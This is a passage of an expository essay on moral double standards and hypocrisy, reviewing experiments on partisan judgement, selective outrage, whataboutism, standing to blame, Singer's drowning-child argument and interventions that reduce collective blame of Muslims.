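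Experimenters can also measure beliefs before participants read the story, for example by asking how often politicians from each party lie for personal gain. They can then look for a double standard among people who expect both parties' politicians to lie equally often. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used a similar method for political facts. They measured people's prior beliefs, gave them imperfect evidence and compared their new beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would hold. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian beliefs, whereas Kahan had argued that reflective people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's position.

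A moral verdict has no such benchmark, because Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how wrong a lie is. Researchers have to adjust for beliefs statistically, and if they measure a belief badly or leave one out, its effect will look like loyalty. Galak and Critcher, for instance, didn't adjust for participants' beliefs about why the politician made his claim.

Researchers can also get an impartial benchmark by hiding the politically sensitive fact. Across four studies with 4,010 participants, *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) compared people who rated the quality of a scientific study before learning its results with people who already knew them. Preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings of those who knew. In a moral version, some participants would judge a politician's lie before learning the politician's party, and others afterwards. Comparing the two groups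 would also show whether partisans are lenient to allies, harsh to opponents or both.

Showing someone both cases side by side tests whether she stands by her different verdicts. Matching verdicts are harder to interpret because she may only want to look fair. The same problem arose with the students who judged Chip and Tyrone.

Of these tests, only asking people directly whether the group should matter can identify a principle of loyalty. Ditto, Clark and colleagues came close to asking this when they described typical experimental results to 401 Americans. Over 90 per cent called it bias to judge one's own side by more lenient standards. But the phrase "more lenient standards" already suggests unfairness, and a person can call something bias without thinking it wrong. A better question would be whether a politician's party should affect how wrong his lie is.

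### Applying the tests to a film of a protest

In a 2012 experiment by Kahan and four colleagues, participants watched a film of protesters who had allegedly harassed passers-by. Some participants believed the protesters opposed abortion, and others believed they supported gay rights. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians or screamed at them. So did people who shared an outlook but thought they were watching different protests. Kahan considers this strong evidence of motivated reasoning, because everyone saw the same film.

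Williams points out that participants may have had strong prior beliefs about how each kind of protester behaves. Kahan's own arithmetic shows how much such beliefs could matter. Suppose a viewer thinks that gay-rights protesters block people at one protest in five, and anti-abortion protesters at one in two. She thinks the film, though ambiguous, favours blocking by 3:1. For the gay-rights protest, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. For the anti-abortion protest, they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. She will say that blocking was probable only at the anti-abortion protest, although she gave the film the same weight both times.

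Kahan argues that participants in experiments of this kind have seen no earlier evidence about the disputed facts. That is true of this protest, but they could still have had expectations about such protesters in general. When viewers answered the questions about blocking and screaming, they reported their conclusions, which combine those expectations with the weight they gave the film. To meet Kahan's own test, the experimenters would have to measure that weight separately.

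The experiment also does not show whether viewers had a double standard about right and wrong. A viewer who condemns only the protesters she thinks blocked the pavement is applying one rule to both groups, even if wishful thinking affected what she saw.

To test for a moral double standard, an experimenter could replace the film with a written report that the protesters blocked a doorway for ten minutes and pushed two people. A week earlier, the experimenter would ask participants how often each group behaves like this, so that the question wouldn't be fresh in their minds. Some participants would judge both protests, and at the end every participant would say whether the protesters' identity should matter.

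This still wouldn't separate the group from its cause, because someone may think that a just cause excuses some obstruction. The report could instead describe both groups protesting against the same increase in parking charges. If participants believed the report and said that a group's identity shouldn't matter, but still judged the group they disliked more harshly, allegiance would be the best explanation.

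### Is open partiality inconsistent?

Some people may answer that it should matter which side someone is on. A voter who thinks everyone owes loyalty to their own side can excuse her party for something she condemns in the other without being morally inconsistent. She may still be unfair, like a referee who openly favours the home team.

Her principle also meets Hare's requirement to judge like cases alike, because "everyone should be lenient to their own side" names no particular person or party. But it commits her to accepting, perhaps reluctantly, that her opponents' supporters should excuse their own liars and condemn hers. If she calls them hypocrites for doing so, she is apparently following a different principle, that everyone should be lenient to her party. She could defend this by saying that her party has better policies, but then she is no longer appealing to loyalty.

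An experimenter can check this by asking what the other party's supporters ought to think. Venzhik, Ruisch and Amit (2025) asked a related question in *Own or Other Integrity in Expected Moral Judgments?* Republicans thought that Democrats should judge them more harshly for breaking the kinds of moral rule that Democrats emphasise, and Democrats thought the same about Republicans and the rules that Republicans emphasise. So partisans accept that the right judgement can depend on who is judging. But they expected opponents to apply the opponents' own values consistently, which is different from thinking that each side should favour its own members.

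Loyalty also seems a better reason to treat an ally differently than to judge his act differently. A mother may visit her son in prison, pay for his lawyer and refuse to criticise him in public, while believing that his theft was as wrong as anyone else's. Similarly, a voter's ties to a politician may give her a reason to keep quiet about his lie, but they don't change what he did to the people he deceived. A survey may therefore detect her loyalty if it asks whether she would criticise him, but not if it asks how wrong the lie was.

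She might also think that she owes an ally the benefit of the doubt. This principle of loyalty would change her beliefs about what he did rather than her standard for judging it. Many people seem to accept a principle like this. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that many participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals guide their factual beliefs, alongside accuracy. Participants who approved of social and emotional goals showed a self-serving bias, and those who disapproved did not. Some people may therefore be willing to defend their biased reasoning openly.

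However, even participants who said they relied only on evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive to do so. Approving of such goals in general is also different from believing that a party's liars deserve leniency. Someone may appeal to loyalty only after a critic points out her double standard. Asking about the principle beforehand in a separate survey would help show whether she already held it.

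## Selective outrage and the charge of hypocrisy

A voter who publicly condemns an opponent's lie but says nothing about an ally's may still think both were wrong. People keep quiet for many reasons besides approval, though critics often treat such selective outrage as proof of a double standard.

### When silence is evidence

Someone with limited time may campaign against one country's prisons because she has lived there, or because she knows little about prisons elsewhere. She may prefer to speak where she has influence, or feel most responsible for what her taxes pay for.

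These are good reasons, but influence and responsibility should usually lead people to criticise their own side more. A party listens to its supporters more than to its opponents, and a government answers to its own voters. So someone who condemns only the other side can't easily use either reason to justify doing so.

A single silence is very weak evidence of partisanship in a person who seldom comments on anything. Suppose an impartial person comments on one scandal in 20, whichever side is involved. She has a 95% chance of ignoring a given scandal on her own side, while a partisan who never criticises allies is certain to ignore it. One silence is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely from the partisan, and ten silences are about 1.7 times as likely. If an impartial newspaper columnist would comment on four scandals in five, a single silence is five times as likely from a partisan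 one.

Silence is better evidence of hypocrisy when it depends on which side did the wrong, and the critic has at least as much knowledge and influence as before. Suppose a writer condemns drone strikes every week under one president, then stops when her own party takes office, although the strikes continue at the same rate. In the same month, writers on the other side start condemning them. She knows as much as before and probably has more influence. She might just have grown tired of the subject, but that wouldn't explain why the other writers took it up when she stopped.

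Even this shows only that allegiance affects what she says. If she readily condemns the new president's strikes when asked, her moral judgements may be consistent.

Criticising an ally doesn't prove impartiality either. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes the "black sheep effect", in which people judge wrongdoers in their own group more harshly than wrongdoers outside it. The effect is strongest when people identify closely with the group or think the wrong threatens its reputation, so a party that denounces a disgraced member may be protecting its reputation.

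### Showing that one can be trusted

Condemning a wrong can also benefit the person who does it. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, ask why people accept a loss to punish selfishness that did not affect them. In their model, some people do best by cooperating when a partner trusts them, and others do best by cheating. Trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing, because the conditions that reward honesty, such as people returning favours, also reward those who protect others. Observers can therefore treat punishment as evidence of trustworthiness, which they can't see directly.

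Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, trusting one of them gains 1 point, and trusting a cheat loses 2. Trusting a random stranger then loses 0.5 points on average. Now suppose 40 per cent of trustworthy people and 10 per cent of cheats can punish with little loss to themselves, and only those people punish. Four out of five punishers are then trustworthy, so trusting a punisher gains 0.4 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). Observers should therefore trust only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for people who lose less by doing it than they gain from being trusted.

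Jordan and colleagues used an online game to test whether people who punish selfishness are more trusted and more trustworthy. One player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with someone else. A second player, who knew whether the first had punished, then decided how much money to send her. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first player chose how much to return. Across 397 pairs, punishers received 16 percentage points more of the second player's money than non-punishers did, and returned 8 points more of the tripled amount.

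Punishment mattered much less when players could also show their character by sharing money. In that case 30 per cent punished, compared with 41 per cent without that option. Punishing raised trust in a player by only 4 points, compared with 37 for sharing, and punishers were no more trustworthy than anyone else. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* similarly reports that being observed increased spending on help more than spending on punishment.

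Letting a wrong pass can damage a reputation too. In *Why we don't always punish*, participants preferred partners who had accepted an unfair offer made to themselves (73 per cent) to partners who had accepted one on somebody else's behalf (45 per cent). They liked third parties who compensated the victim best.

These games explain why people might condemn wrongs in public, but not why they would single out their opponents' wrongs, since the players had no parties to be loyal to. Perhaps an audience that shares the speaker's politics trusts her more when she attacks an opponent and less when she attacks an ally. An angry post also takes almost no effort, and by the model's logic, a signal that cheats can easily send shouldn't earn much trust.

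### Rewards for outrage online

On social media, people who condemn something are rewarded with likes and shares within minutes. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, 2021). When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, she expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day she tweeted.

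The effect is small. Someone who posts one outraged tweet a day would post one extra every five to seven weeks, even if the extra feedback continued. Brady and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across a large network, and that people with a long history on Twitter have already done most of their learning. Consistent with the second point, recent feedback had less effect on longer-established users.

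Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own ideology. They may have learned this from their networks, or people who were already more prone to outrage may have chosen those networks. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network, nine of them outraged in one condition and none in the other. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one.

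In the first experiment, people who had seen the outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1 on their first choice, before receiving any likes. The other group favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to 1. Outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both came to choose them more often. However, the experimenters gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the results show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about those rewards in everyday life.

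The program also recorded only whether a tweet expressed outrage, not whether the outrage was aimed at an ally or an opponent. Likes would make outrage selective if followers rewarded anger at opponents more than anger at allies. That seems very likely in a partisan network, but this study did not test it.

Readers may also misjudge how angry someone is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their messages. Observers who read the messages consistently overestimated that outrage. A person's outrage may therefore look more selective than it is, because readers exaggerate her anger at the wrongs she mentions and don't see any anger she feels about others.

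If people express outrage partly for their reputation, they should express more of it under their own names than anonymously. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones across 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions. This fits the prediction, although the people who chose to give their names may already have been angrier.

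### Reluctance to call a wrong less bad

Concern for reputation can also distort how people compare two wrongs. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025), in *Reluctance to Downplay*, ran seven experiments with 6,075 Americans. In one, 1,168 people chose punishments, on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 10 (the death penalty), for the film producer Harvey Weinstein and the comedian Louis CK. More than 80 women had accused Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five had accused Louis CK of milder misconduct. People punished Weinstein more harshly in either order, but the gap was 2.93 points when they judged Louis CK first and only 2.09 points when they judged Weinstein first.

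The difference was more striking with prison sentences. In an experiment with 585 people, the two crimes in each pair differed only in number, such as a knife attack on one person or on two. People who saw the lesser crime first gave both crimes the same sentence 23 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who saw the worse crime first.

Perhaps anger at the worse crime carried over to the lesser one, as condemnation of the footbridge push seems to carry over to the switch. To test this, Geiser and colleagues showed 593 people both crimes side by side. People answered "equal" 35 per cent of the time when asked which criminal deserved more punishment, but 60 per cent of the time when asked which deserved less, although the two questions are logically the same.

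A further experiment described two drunk drivers, one who killed one pedestrian and one who killed three. When people said what punishment the drivers should receive, asking about "less" rather than "more" raised the share of "equal" answers from 27 to 46 per cent. When they predicted what a court would do, the share rose only from 12.5 to 16.6 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. So people can see the difference in severity, but many don't want to endorse it. Geiser and colleagues acknowledge that "should" questions may also seem more subjective.

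The fear of looking callous appears to be justified. In the last experiment, 785 people read about someone discussing two celebrities accused of sexual assault, one with four alleged victims and the other with 30. The table shows how moral they rated the speaker on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question to the speaker | Distinguished the cases | Treated them alike |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worse offender deserve more punishment? | 5.51 | 3.58 |
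| Does the lesser offender deserve less punishment? | 4.42 | 5.16 |

The speaker who distinguished the cases said "much more" or "much less", and "somewhat less" might have done him less harm. Still, the result suggests that an honest partisan risks looking like an apologist if she says that an ally's offence is less serious than an opponent's, even when it is. She will do better if she says that the opponent's offence was worse, or doesn't mention the ally at all, but an observer could then mistake her caution for a double standard.

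### Governments that criticise their rivals

Governments also choose whom to condemn. In the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, they make recommendations on each other's human-rights records. Many governments review each country, so researchers can compare how its friends and rivals respond to the same record. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners. Later research on the same reviews found that governments tend to challenge adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten those governments' hold on power, and to raise safer topics with friends.

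Governments can't easily defend this by saying that they speak where they have influence. Terman and Voeten found that countries accepted criticism from partners more often than nearly identical criticism from others. Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, argues that condemnation by adversaries often provokes a counterproductive response. A government that only wanted to improve human rights would apparently criticise its allies more than it does. (It may do so in private, which the public record would miss.)

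In the UChicago News interview *When does shaming work*, Terman explains that leaders condemn rivals whatever they believe, because doing so gives them a strategic advantage. They usually criticise allies only when they care strongly about the norm that was broken. Criticism of an ally is therefore better evidence of a government's convictions than criticism of a rival. But a government that accuses a rival of torture for strategic reasons may still be telling the truth.

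### "You condemn this but not that"

In May 2021, Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry accused them of double standards. It said that in 2013 the United States had forced down the Bolivian president's plane in Vienna to catch Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Snowden was not on board. Critics call this kind of reply whataboutism, and logicians have long called it *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

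A charge of hypocrisy can mean that the critic is insincere, that she has no standing to blame anyone, or that the act she condemned was not wrong. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs different evidence.

Accusing a critic of hypocrisy can be a reasonable way to question their sincerity. If a government condemns forced landings only when its rivals carry them out, its anger is probably not about forced landings. Such insincerity matters most when the audience has to take the critic's word for what happened, and much less when everyone agrees that the plane landed and the police arrested a passenger.

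The reply fails as a defence of the act, because if the two landings were alike, both may have been wrong. A critic who condemned the Minsk landing and excused the other has to give up one of those verdicts. But anyone who concludes from this that the Minsk landing was acceptable is assuming, without argument, that she was right to excuse the other one.

A comparison can still affect what punishment is fair. At the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Karl Dönitz's lawyer presented evidence that the US Navy had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but did not count those breaches towards his sentence. Counting them would have meant punishing a German for something the victors had also done.

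### Does a hypocrite lose the right to blame?

The challenge to a critic's standing is harder to assess. The person making it accepts that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer may deserve blame, but denies that this critic has the right to blame him. Philosophers usually discuss critics who do what they condemn, but the same challenge can apply to critics who excuse the same conduct in their allies.

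The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame violates the equal standing of persons. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's resentment and indignation. A hypocrite protects her own interest by not blaming herself, while denying the same protection to others who have done no worse. Wallace thinks blaming others commits a person to examining her own conduct and to changing it if she finds the same fault.

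Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argued in 2018 that someone who is hypocritical about a norm forfeits the right to blame others for breaking it. Such a person, in their account, is disposed to blame others but not herself for breaking the norm, without any justification for the difference. They argue that this disposition amounts to rejecting the equality of persons, which they think gives people the right to blame each other. A partisan who blames only opponents seems to reject equality in much the same way, so the argument should apply to her too.

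Rejecting the basis of a right doesn't obviously mean losing the right. Someone who thinks her enemies should not get fair trials is still entitled to one herself. Fritz and Miller need to show why blame is different. Wallace's argument has a smaller problem. The unfairness he describes doesn't require the hypocrite to stop blaming others, because she could remove it just as well by blaming herself and her allies too.

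The philosopher Macalester Bell rejected the standing requirement in 2013. She argued that a critic's faults don't make her blame inappropriate, and that blame can be valuable whoever expresses it, for example by alerting the wrongdoer to his fault or taking a stand against what he did. In Bell's view, a hypocrite deserves criticism for her hypocrisy, but the person she blames can't use it to avoid answering her.

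If only governments with clean records could condemn torture, hardly any could, and tortured prisoners would lose most of their defenders. Those who think critics need standing can reply that a hypocrite may still say that torture is wrong, and loses only the right to express indignation or demand an answer. This narrower requirement protects prisoners better, but it matters much less in politics, where the main question is usually whether the accusation is true. The requirement is more plausible in private life, where a man who constantly lies to his wife is in a poor position to demand that she apologise for lying to him.

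### Do such replies persuade people?

Accusations of hypocrisy do reduce public support for criticism of another country, at least when the comparison is close. In 2021, researchers asked 2,452 Americans to read about two imaginary events in 2027. In one, Russia, Turkey or Germany abused refugees in detention centres, and in the other, one of these countries secretly funded a candidate in a French election. The United States condemned the country and threatened to punish it. The country then made no comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of a double standard. The table shows how much each accusation reduced support for the US response, in percentage points, compared with no comment.

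| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

People therefore responded most to a "what about" that would be good evidence of a double standard, and least to one that changed the subject. The reply worked about as well from Russia as from Germany, presumably because it concerned America's record and not the speaker's. But the story always said that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, and people might trust Russia less without that.

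The experiment didn't ask whether abusing refugees or interfering in elections was wrong, so people may have turned against the American response while condemning the act as much as ever. Their other answers give this some support. Doubt that the criticism reflected a genuine American commitment accounted for about 32 per cent of the fall in approval, and doubt that the United States was the best country to police such conduct accounted for 12 per cent. Only 5 per cent came from seeing the two countries as morally equivalent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, since people may have reported such doubts because they already disapproved of the United States. They tentatively suggest that the reply worked mainly by making the United States look insincere, and to a lesser extent by undermining its standing.

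A second experiment, with 3,200 Americans in January 2022, tested ways the United States could respond to the accusation. Dismissing it as a distraction did not restore approval in either story. In the election story, neither admitting fault nor claiming better motives restored approval. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees recovered 8 points of approval, while admitting the mistreatment and describing steps to correct it recovered 11.

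## What people do when shown their own inconsistency

Someone who points out an inconsistency between two moral judgements usually wants a particular one to change, but the person criticised may change the other, or neither. The philosopher Peter Singer published the best-known example in 1972. A man passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He can wade in and save her, but his clothes will get muddy. Nearly everyone says he must save her. Yet most people excuse someone who buys new clothes with money that a charity could have used to save a child abroad.

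Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is. Someone who holds both of the usual verdicts can respond to him in at least five ways:

- find a relevant difference, for example that the man at the pond is the only person who can help;
- condemn both, as Singer does, and accept that much ordinary spending is wrong;
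- excuse both, and say that the man may leave the child to drown;
- reject Singer's principle as too demanding;
- live with the conflict, admitting that she can't name a difference but keeping both verdicts.

Rejecting the principle defeats Singer's argument, but someone who does so still judges two cases differently when they look alike, and she still needs a relevant difference between them. She can reasonably live with the conflict for a while if she suspects that a difference exists and keeps looking for it. Once she accepts that there isn't one, she is being morally inconsistent.

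Condemning both acts and excusing both are equally consistent. Most people find condemning both more plausible because they are surer about the pond than about the charity. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold three claims that can't all be true, with the degrees of confidence in the table. If they first treat the claims as independent, they can work out what to believe by ruling out the case in which all three are true and rescaling the probabilities of the other cases so that they add up to 1. For Ann, the case ruled out had a probability of 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.55.

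| Claim | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the child in the pond is wrong | 99% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Keeping the money is permissible | 70% | 33% | 95% | 80% |
| No relevant difference separates the two | 80% | 55% | 80% | 19% |

Ann now thinks she should probably give the money away, while Ben concludes that there must be a difference he hasn't found. They noticed the same inconsistency and reasoned in the same way, but Ben started out more confident that keeping his money was acceptable. If he was more confident because he wanted to keep it, reasoning this way won't correct for that.

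### Does distance matter?

Peter Unger, an American philosopher, sided with Singer in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, a driver refuses to take a man with a badly injured leg to hospital because the blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the seats of his vintage car. The man loses the leg. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, and over 30 more children die as a result. People condemn the driver and excuse the other person, though helping would have cost the driver fifty times as much and prevented less harm.

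Unger thinks the second verdict comes from psychological influences with no moral importance, chiefly the fact that the children's need is less conspicuous than the injured man's. This is a debunking argument, which challenges a person's grounds for a belief. According to *Debunking Moral Beliefs*, such an argument shows that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false, so the person should suspend judgement. Unger's psychological explanation would therefore leave the person with no view on whether it is wrong to throw the letter away. To conclude that it is wrong, she also needs the comparison with the driver.

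Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, objects that cases like these differ in too many ways to test whether distance matters, so she constructed a more closely matched pair. In both cases, a visitor to a foreign country is the only person who knows that some children are drowning, and she can certainly save one of them by putting $500 into a machine. In one case the children are in a pond beside her, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Kamm judges that the visitor has a stronger duty to the nearby child. When a verdict conflicts with a simple principle, she advises philosophers in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) to look for another principle that fits all their verdicts, even if it is surprising, rather than dismiss the verdict because of the conflict.

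Lerner (2013) describes the general choice that divides Unger and Kamm. When a principle conflicts with a verdict on a case, some philosophers keep the principle by default and others keep the verdict. Lerner argues against favouring principles, partly because people readily accept false generalisations such as "all ducks lay eggs", forgetting that males don't. Someone who agrees that we should always prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice may be overlooking exceptions in the same way.

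But verdicts on cases are not obviously more reliable. Kamm's argument depends on a fairly subtle difference between two unusual cases, and even philosophers judge simpler cases differently depending on the order in which they see them. Her conclusion also may not excuse the person who ignores UNICEF, because if distance only weakens the duty to help, the weaker duty may still require a sum as small as $100.

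### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of how to settle such conflicts in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adapted a method that Nelson Goodman had proposed in 1955 for justifying rules of inference. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with considered judgements, leaving out any that a person makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer.
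2. Look for principles that would account for these judgements.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise one or the other.
4. Compare the result with rival principles and with background beliefs, for example about how people and societies work.
5. Continue until everything fits, and start again if a new case disturbs the fit.

Philosophers call the result of the first three steps narrow reflective equilibrium, and the result of all five wide reflective equilibrium.

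The first step would exclude many of the judgements that psychologists study. A meat-eater's judgement about eating pigs would be suspect because she gains from it, and so would a well-off person's judgement about keeping his money. But Singer's readers can't simply discard every judgement in which they have a stake, because almost everyone with money to spare has a stake in whether it's acceptable to keep it.

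In a doctoral dissertation, Fanselow objects that Rawls's method relies on moral intuitions without explaining why they deserve any credibility, and that it requires people to revise either the intuition or the principle without determining which. Defenders usually reply that a person should make whichever change disturbs the rest of her beliefs least. That is sensible, but Ann and Ben could each follow this advice, reach an equilibrium and still disagree about charity.

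### Reasoning from case to case

In ordinary arguments, people seldom work out principles. They say "you wouldn't accept that if it were your sister". In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described this as moral consistency reasoning. Applied to the pond, it has these steps:

1. A person responds in opposite ways to two cases. She condemns the man at the pond and excuses the shopper.
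2. She notices, or somebody points out, that the cases seem alike in every way that matters.
3. She looks for a morally relevant difference and suggests that the distant child is a stranger.
4. She tests this on other cases. The child in the pond was a stranger too, so the suggestion fails.
5. If no difference survives, she gives up one response, normally the one that is weaker or has less support from her other judgements.
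6. The change may conflict with her response to a third case, such as spending money on a holiday, and she repeats the process.

Nobody has to state a general principle, although an unstated one may be guiding her. The responses can be feelings or motives as well as beliefs. If she believes that she should give to charity but feels no guilt about giving nothing, the comparison with the pond might make her feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a comparatively optimistic view, on which consistency reasoning is well suited to handling clashes between fast, emotional reactions and slower thinking.

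The fourth step is harder than it looks because, if Dancy and Kamm are right, a feature can matter in one context and not in another. Distance doesn't excuse someone who fires a missile at a far-off village, for example, but it might still weaken a duty to rescue. A person therefore needs test cases that resemble the original pair fairly closely, and she has to judge for herself which cases those are.

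In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May say that moral attitudes can change through consistency reasoning, reasoning from principles and relying on other people's judgement. Their examples include charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. They think reasoning works best when people do it together. This seems right, since a friend has less reason to overlook a bad excuse than the person making it does.

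### One counterexample

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether people would revise their belief that, when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as they can. Most people endorse this principle. Some participants first judged a case in which a surgeon could save five patients by taking another patient's organs, an operation nearly everyone rejects. The control group judged other stories. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider, and the researchers invited them back about six hours later.

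People who had judged the organ case agreed with the principle less than those who hadn't, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. These figures come from the 67 people, out of an original 195, who returned after the delay. A second experiment, in which 117 of 373 people completed both parts, gave similar results. It also included two groups who rated the principle only after the delay. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't read about the organs would agree more with the principle 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the case had made no difference.

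Nobody had told the participants that their answers conflicted, and unrelated questions disguised the study's purpose, so Horne and colleagues reasonably conclude that people weren't just trying to look consistent. But participants may have changed how they understood the principle rather than whether they believed it. A person might first take "whatever means necessary" to include breaking the speed limit, and only later realise that it includes cutting up a patient. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that people could have read the sentence in this weaker way, though they think the stronger reading is plausible.

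People became less committed to the principle here because hardly any of them were willing to approve of the operation. Horne and colleagues accept that people with stronger convictions might instead deny that the principle applies to the case, especially if they have already defended the principle in public.

### Choosing between two dilemmas

When neither verdict is so firm, people make different corrections. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked each of 300 people online what they would do in one of three problems. In the first, flipping a switch diverts a boxcar away from three workers and kills one man on a side track. In the second, flipping a switch drops a man in front of the boxcar, which kills him and saves five workers. In the third, both emergencies happen at once and there is time to flip only one switch.

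| Problem | Divert, saving three | Drop the man, saving five | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert alone | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Drop alone | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both together | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

Diverting the boxcar fell from the most popular choice to the least popular. Barak-Corren and Bazerman infer that a direct comparison leads people to abandon the intention principle, which permits diverting the boxcar but forbids using a man's body to stop it. They think people turn to principles that are easier to state, such as saving the most lives or never causing harm.

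The fall from 75.5 to 18.1 per cent exaggerates the change, however, because people willing to do either would naturally save five instead of three. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert, about 41 per cent should choose dropping in the combined problem without changing their minds, which leaves 34.5 per cent for diverting. Only 18.1 per cent chose to divert, so the comparison deterred roughly half of the people who would only divert. Most of that loss went to doing nothing, which rose by nearly 13 points, while dropping rose by 4. The rise in doing nothing was only borderline significant (*p* = .051).

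The comparison therefore seems to have led some people to refuse both acts, and perhaps a few to accept both. In later experiments that required a choice between the two harmful acts, people preferred the one that saved more lives. However, people in the first experiment said what they would do, and someone might choose to do nothing because she couldn't bring herself to act, even if she thought she should.

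### Blaming a whole group

These dilemmas don't involve anyone's loyalties. In *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018) studied a double standard that does involve them, in which people hold Muslims in general responsible for a terrorist attack but don't hold white people or Christians responsible for attacks by white extremists. Non-Muslim Americans rated Muslims' responsibility for the 2015 attacks in Paris at about 36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

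The researchers first compared eight videos. The most effective was a two-minute interview in which a Muslim American woman observes that people don't blame all Christians for the Ku Klux Klan. When they repeated the test with 582 people, those who watched it gave an average rating of 20, compared with 30 for those who saw no video, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. A separate group had predicted that the video would make no difference.

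Bruneau and colleagues then replaced the video with questions. Participants rated how responsible they and other white Americans were for three massacres by white extremists. Next they rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan, were for an attack by Muslim extremists, and finally how responsible Muslims in general were. They rated Muslims in general at 18 on average, compared with 35 among people who had skipped the earlier questions. In a further study with slightly different questions, the averages were 12 and 34. When questions about participants' own biases were added, the average was 9, not significantly lower than 12. The reductions ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 standard deviations.

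Correcting people's factual beliefs didn't have this effect. Participants in another group guessed that Muslims had committed 39 per cent of recent terrorist attacks in Europe. The researchers then told them the true figure was under 2 per cent, but the participants still blamed Muslims as much as the control group did.

The questions worked partly because of their order. Participants had not yet said how much they blamed Muslims, so they could avoid an inconsistency without admitting to one. In the same way, the students who judged Chip and Tyrone carried their first answer over to the second story. If people had first rated Muslims at 35, they could have been just as consistent by giving white Americans 35 too. Bruneau and colleagues did not test the reverse order, but they suspect that people would feel trapped and become defensive. They cite research in which reminding people that they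 had wasted water led some to use less and others to decide that saving water mattered less.

Some participants may also have kept the slider near zero because they had just put it there several times. An experimenter could test this by first asking another group about something that obviously deserves a zero, such as bakers' responsibility for a plane crash. Repetition can't easily explain why the questions also reduced dehumanising descriptions of Muslims and signatures on anti-Muslim petitions, but those effects were much smaller, around a quarter of a standard deviation.

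The 2018 studies measured blame only immediately after the exercise. Bruneau, Kteily and others later repeated it in Spain and followed people for a year. According to Reynolds (2019), in *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism*, white Spaniards who answered the questions gave an average blame rating of 16, compared with about 44 in the control group. They still blamed Muslims significantly less a month later, even though Muslim extremists had carried out a large attack in Spain since then. After a year there was only a trend in that direction. Cosmos' *Highlighting hypocrisy reduces anti-Muslim sentiment* makes a stronger claim, that the effect lasted for at least a year among more than 600 people. Reynolds adds that the effect was strongest in people who cared most about being consistent, which supports the researchers' explanation better than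 the averages do.

### Defending a view one never held

People accused of judging two cases inconsistently may point to a difference between the cases that they have only just thought of. Haidt (2001, quoted in Stanley, 2019) claimed that moral reasoning is "usually a post hoc construction" that people produce after reaching a judgement.

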